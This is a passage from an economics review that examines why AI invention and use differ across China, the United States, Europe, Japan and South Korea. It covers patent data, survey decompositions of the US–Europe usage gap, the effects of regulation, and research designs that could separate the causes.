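The four missing links matter less the more often the test misses real ones. The next table shows how likely the observed pattern would be under each explanation if the test found 80% of real links, and if it found only 30%. Both calculations assume that the test reports a link 5% of the time when none exists, and that its errors in one country are unrelated to its errors in another.

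| Explanation | Links predicted | Chance of the observed pattern, strong test (80%) | Chance of the observed pattern, weak test (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent incentives | 1 | 65% | 24% |
| Private capital | 2 | 14% | 18% |
| State coordination | 3 | 3% | 13% |
| Industrial structure | 4 | 0.6% | 10% |

The evidence would favour patent incentives over industrial structure by more than 100 to 1 with the strong test, but by only 2.5 to 1 with the weak one. Guidetti and colleagues do not estimate how many links their test would miss, but inventors filed so few patents on AI-enhanced robots before 2010 that it is probably closer to the weak test.

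Japan and South Korea are the most informative cases because both have strong manufacturing and active governments. The missing links there are therefore evidence against both state coordination and industrial structure as explanations. But Japan does have a link when patents are grouped by filing authority, and South Korean applicants have one between AI and traditional robots.

The South Korean result could be a labelling problem, because the keyword search may have classed some AI-enhanced robots, such as vacuum cleaners that map a room, as traditional. If it misclassified many South Korean robots, the country may have the link that both explanations predict. Researchers could easily check this by reading a sample of the patents.

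The causes may also work only in combination. State coordination, for instance, might help only in a country with many factories. Four causes, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, and five economies can show at most five of them. China's history does not help much in separating the causes either, because its robot market, internet companies, industrial plans and patent subsidies all grew during the same few years.

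### Policies, dates and trends

Governments often respond to a technology's success instead of causing it. In March 2016, days after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul, the South Korean government promised about 1 trillion won for AI research over five years. South Korea's AI spending and AI patents probably both rose after that, although the breakthrough came before the funding.

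Matching policies to dates afterwards makes this problem worse. Guidetti and colleagues list 27 structural breaks by country, 11 of them in 2015, when all five economies have at least one. They list national events, such as Made in China 2025 and the founding of OpenAI, beside the breaks. But a Chinese industrial strategy cannot easily explain why American, European, Japanese and South Korean patents changed course in the same year. Something that reached every country at once, such as the spread of deep learning, is a more likely cause. The breaks may also cluster in 2015 because it was the latest year in which the method could detect one, since it requires several years of data on each side.

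Almost any year has an event that could seem to explain a break in patenting. For a 2002 break in European robot patents, Guidetti and colleagues list robotics applications around the changeover to the euro. Google's purchase of the robot maker Boston Dynamics would have fitted a break in 2013, and AlphaGo would have fitted one in 2016. A fairer test would first list the policies and the delay expected for each, then check whether breaks follow them more often than they would by chance.

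China's late start also makes the cause hard to trace, because its AI and robot patents took off at the same time as much else in the country, from car sales to university enrolment. Researchers could run a placebo test by replacing AI patents with Chinese furniture patents, which should have no effect on robots. If the same test also linked furniture patents to AI-enhanced robots, general growth would be the more likely explanation.

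*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) applies a check of this kind to a different question, whether AI raised productivity in European industries. In industries where the share of firms using AI in 2025 was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points a year faster between 2022 and 2024. There was no clear relation from 2015 to 2019, before most of these firms had AI. A permanent advantage of those industries therefore cannot easily explain the later result, but that result still does not prove that AI raised productivity.

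The five economies influence one another, so they provide less evidence about causes than five isolated ones would. China's planners drew on Germany's Industry 4.0 programme when they wrote Made in China 2025, the United States restricted chip exports partly in response to China's progress in AI, and inventors everywhere cite foreign patents. Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in the 1880s that societies which copy a custom from one another do not provide independent evidence about its causes.

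### AI use in the United States and Europe

The use of AI is easier to study than its invention, because researchers can survey thousands of workers and firms in each country. The most comparable surveys cover the United States and Europe but not China, Japan or South Korea. In early 2026, Bick and colleagues surveyed about 21,000 workers in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. They also used official surveys of firms.

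| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs, early 2026 | 43% | 32% (six countries) |
| Workers who use generative AI outside work | 61% | 43–55% (six countries) |
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services, early 2025 | 7% | 4% (EU) |
| Firms that use AI for any purpose, 2025 | 17% or 34% | 20% (EU) |

The gap between American and European workers is wider when measured by time spent using AI. American workers spent 5.2% of their working hours using AI, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. The gap is also growing, as the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States between mid-2025 and early 2026 but by no more than 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy.

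The figures for firms are much less certain. Until November 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used to produce goods or services, while the EU also asked about marketing, accounting and other purposes. Bick and colleagues used the relation between the two measures in Europe to project that 34% of American firms used AI for any purpose. When the bureau first asked the broader question, only 17% said they did. The United States is well ahead of the EU if the projection is right, but slightly behind it if the survey result is.

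The EU survey asks about eight specific technologies, which may remind firms of uses that the bureau's single general question misses. The results also depend on who answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. Its figure for Germany was 65%, compared with 26% in the EU survey, although its sample appears to include too many large firms.

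American use has kept rising since. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts it at 24.6% of businesses in early October 2026. Willison's chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) shows a recent average of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. Comparing these figures with the EU's 20% would exaggerate any American lead, because the EU figure is from early 2025.

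Countries that use AI widely do not necessarily invent much of it. More than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used AI in 2025, the highest shares in the EU, but none of the three produced a notable model that year. The reasons firms use AI may therefore explain little about who invents it.

### Splitting the gap

Price does not explain why Americans use more AI, since a ChatGPT subscription costs about the same in Europe before tax. Bick and colleagues tested whether the kinds of jobs, firms and workers in each country could explain it. They used an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits a gap into two parts:

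gap = (difference in mix × American rates of use) + (European mix × difference in rates of use)

Suppose half of American workers are in offices, where 60% use AI, and half are in shops, where 20% do. The national rate is 40%. In a European country, 30% of workers are in offices, where 50% use AI, and 70% are in shops, where 20% do, so the national rate is 29%. With American rates of use and the European mix of jobs, the rate would be 32%. The mix therefore explains 8 points of the 11-point gap, and lower use by office workers explains the other 3. *Mind the Gap* prints the formula for this split with the American mix in the second part, which is probably a misprint, because the second part would then be 5 points instead of 3 and the total would be 13 instead of 11.

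The actual gap was 10.9 points on average over both surveys. Industry, occupation and firm size accounted for about 4.1 points, and age, education and sex for about 2.0, leaving 4.8 points unexplained. The results vary widely by country, however. The mix of workers and firms accounts for Sweden's entire gap, while Britain would use even less AI if its mix were like America's.

Management may explain some of the remaining differences. American firms score well in an international survey of management practices, and across nine countries, management scores have a correlation of 0.83 with the share of firms using AI in production. Nine countries are too few to rule out other causes, but the pattern also appears within countries. In Britain in 2023, 20% of firms in the top tenth by management score used AI, compared with 2% in the bottom tenth.

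Bick and colleagues also asked workers whether their employers encouraged them to use AI. Among those who had received no AI tools or training, 47% of the encouraged workers used AI, compared with 10% of those who weren't encouraged. When they added encouragement to the decomposition, it accounted for 80% of the whole gap, or about 8.7 points.

That leaves only about 2 points for everything else, although the mix of workers and firms had previously accounted for 6. Encouragement is probably more common in large firms and office jobs, so some of the difference first attributed to that mix was then attributed to encouragement. The split depends on which factors researchers include and is not a list of causes. Encouragement may also be partly a result of AI use, since managers may promote tools their staff already like.

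Sadun (2026), in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, asks why European employers encourage AI less. They may lack information or face resistance from experts whose skills AI makes less valuable. They may also be adapting sensibly to national rules. If a German company holds back because it could not easily reorganise its staff afterwards, employment law is the underlying cause and acts through the lack of encouragement. The decomposition has no separate term for regulation, so it would attribute the whole effect to encouragement.

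Workplaces cannot fully explain the gap, because Americans also use more AI outside work. The gap is proportionally larger at work, which suggests that employers or employment rules widen an existing difference. In *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"*, Demirer (2026) doubts that culture explains the gap, since surveys find low trust in AI in both places.

Demirer has some evidence on regulation. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, European firms' use of information technology fell by 20% relative to that of American firms. This comparison is better than a simple ranking because any permanent difference between the two groups cancels out. But the comparison concerns cloud computing, which firms also use for many things besides AI, and the estimated effect of the law would include the effects of anything else that changed in only one of the two places around 2018.

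Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied regulation and AI use more directly, in 24 industries across 15 EU countries. Their method relies on a law affecting some industries more than others. Suppose a country with strict job protection trails a country with weak protection in AI use by 10 points in hotels, where staff change often, but by only 4 points in water supply, where they rarely do. The researchers would attribute the extra 6 points to the law, because national differences that affect both industries equally cancel out.

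Cette and colleagues found that strict job protection was associated with less AI use in industries with high staff turnover. So were rules that limit competition among suppliers of energy, transport and business services. Industries that had invested more in management and computer skills used more AI. Cette and colleagues measured these factors before AI use rose sharply, so later success with AI cannot have affected the measurements.

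The result for job protection is clear for firms that use at least three kinds of AI, but not for the choice between using some AI and none. Strict laws may therefore limit how many kinds of AI firms use more than whether they use any. The study leaves out American firms, so it helps to explain differences within Europe but cannot show how many of Bick and colleagues' 4.8 unexplained points come from regulation.

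### Designs that could separate the causes

Comparing regions within a country would hold national laws, language and much of the economy constant. Chinese local governments, for instance, withdrew patent subsidies at different times after 2021. If patent incentives created the link between AI and robotics, the link should weaken first in the places that withdrew subsidies first. Researchers would need the exact date of each local change, inventors' addresses, and evidence that officials did not choose the timing because of local trends in patenting.

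They would also need newer data. Even if half of the 7,626 families of AI-enhanced robot patents in Guidetti and colleagues' data were Chinese and all dated from 2011 to 2018, China's 31 provincial-level regions would average only about 15 each a year. That is too few to measure a trend in most regions, though the growth in Chinese patenting since then may have solved this problem.

Sudden changes in funding can show whether AI research leads to robot inventions. The ideal case is a cut or increase that affects AI laboratories but not robotics laboratories, for reasons unrelated to either field's prospects. Researchers could then follow robot companies that had worked closely with the affected laboratories and see whether their patents changed more than those of other robot companies. This would require grant records that name individual researchers and reliable links from those names to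 patents. Researchers may also have to wait until the 2030s to see the effects of the 2025 changes in US federal budgets, because business productivity took about eight years to respond clearly to American civilian research funding.

A synthetic comparison country is a weighted average of other countries, with the weights chosen so that the average closely follows the country of interest before a policy begins. A researcher studying Japan's New Robot Strategy of 2015 might find that a mix of 50% South Korea, 30% Germany and 20% Taiwan best matches Japan's earlier robot patents. If Japan then had 120 patents for every 100 in the synthetic version, the estimated effect would be a 20% increase. The researcher would then repeat the exercise for every comparison country, as if each had adopted the policy. With 19 comparison countries, Japan would show the largest effect by chance one time in twenty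 even if the policy did nothing.

This design needs comparison countries that the policy did not affect and a long record from before the policy. Both are hard to find for AI, because most rich countries adopted AI strategies within a few years of one another and their companies compete in the same markets. China's growth in AI patents is almost impossible to reproduce with an average of other countries, because it was faster than growth in any of them.

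Researchers could also compare one multinational company's laboratories in several countries. The laboratories would share management and funding, so differences between them would point to national conditions. Earlier research on computers, which Bick and colleagues discuss, gives a reason to try this. American-owned sites in Europe scored higher on management than European firms, which suggests that part of a "national" difference stays with companies when they operate abroad.

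The data behind *Owning the Intelligence* already identify 11,505 multinationals with AI patents, but researchers would have to add inventors' addresses to find out where each invention was made. They would also have to account for companies choosing their locations. A firm that opens its AI laboratory in Zurich probably went there for the engineers, so the laboratory's success would not show what Swiss institutions do for an average company.

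Takeovers partly avoid this problem, because the buyer gets laboratories whose locations somebody else chose. Boston Dynamics stayed in Massachusetts when its ownership passed from Google to Japan's SoftBank in 2017 and to South Korea's Hyundai in 2021. If owners from different systems bring different amounts of AI into robots, the amount of AI in its patents should change with the owner. One company could easily be an exception, so researchers would need to compare dozens of such takeovers with similar robot makers that kept the same owner.
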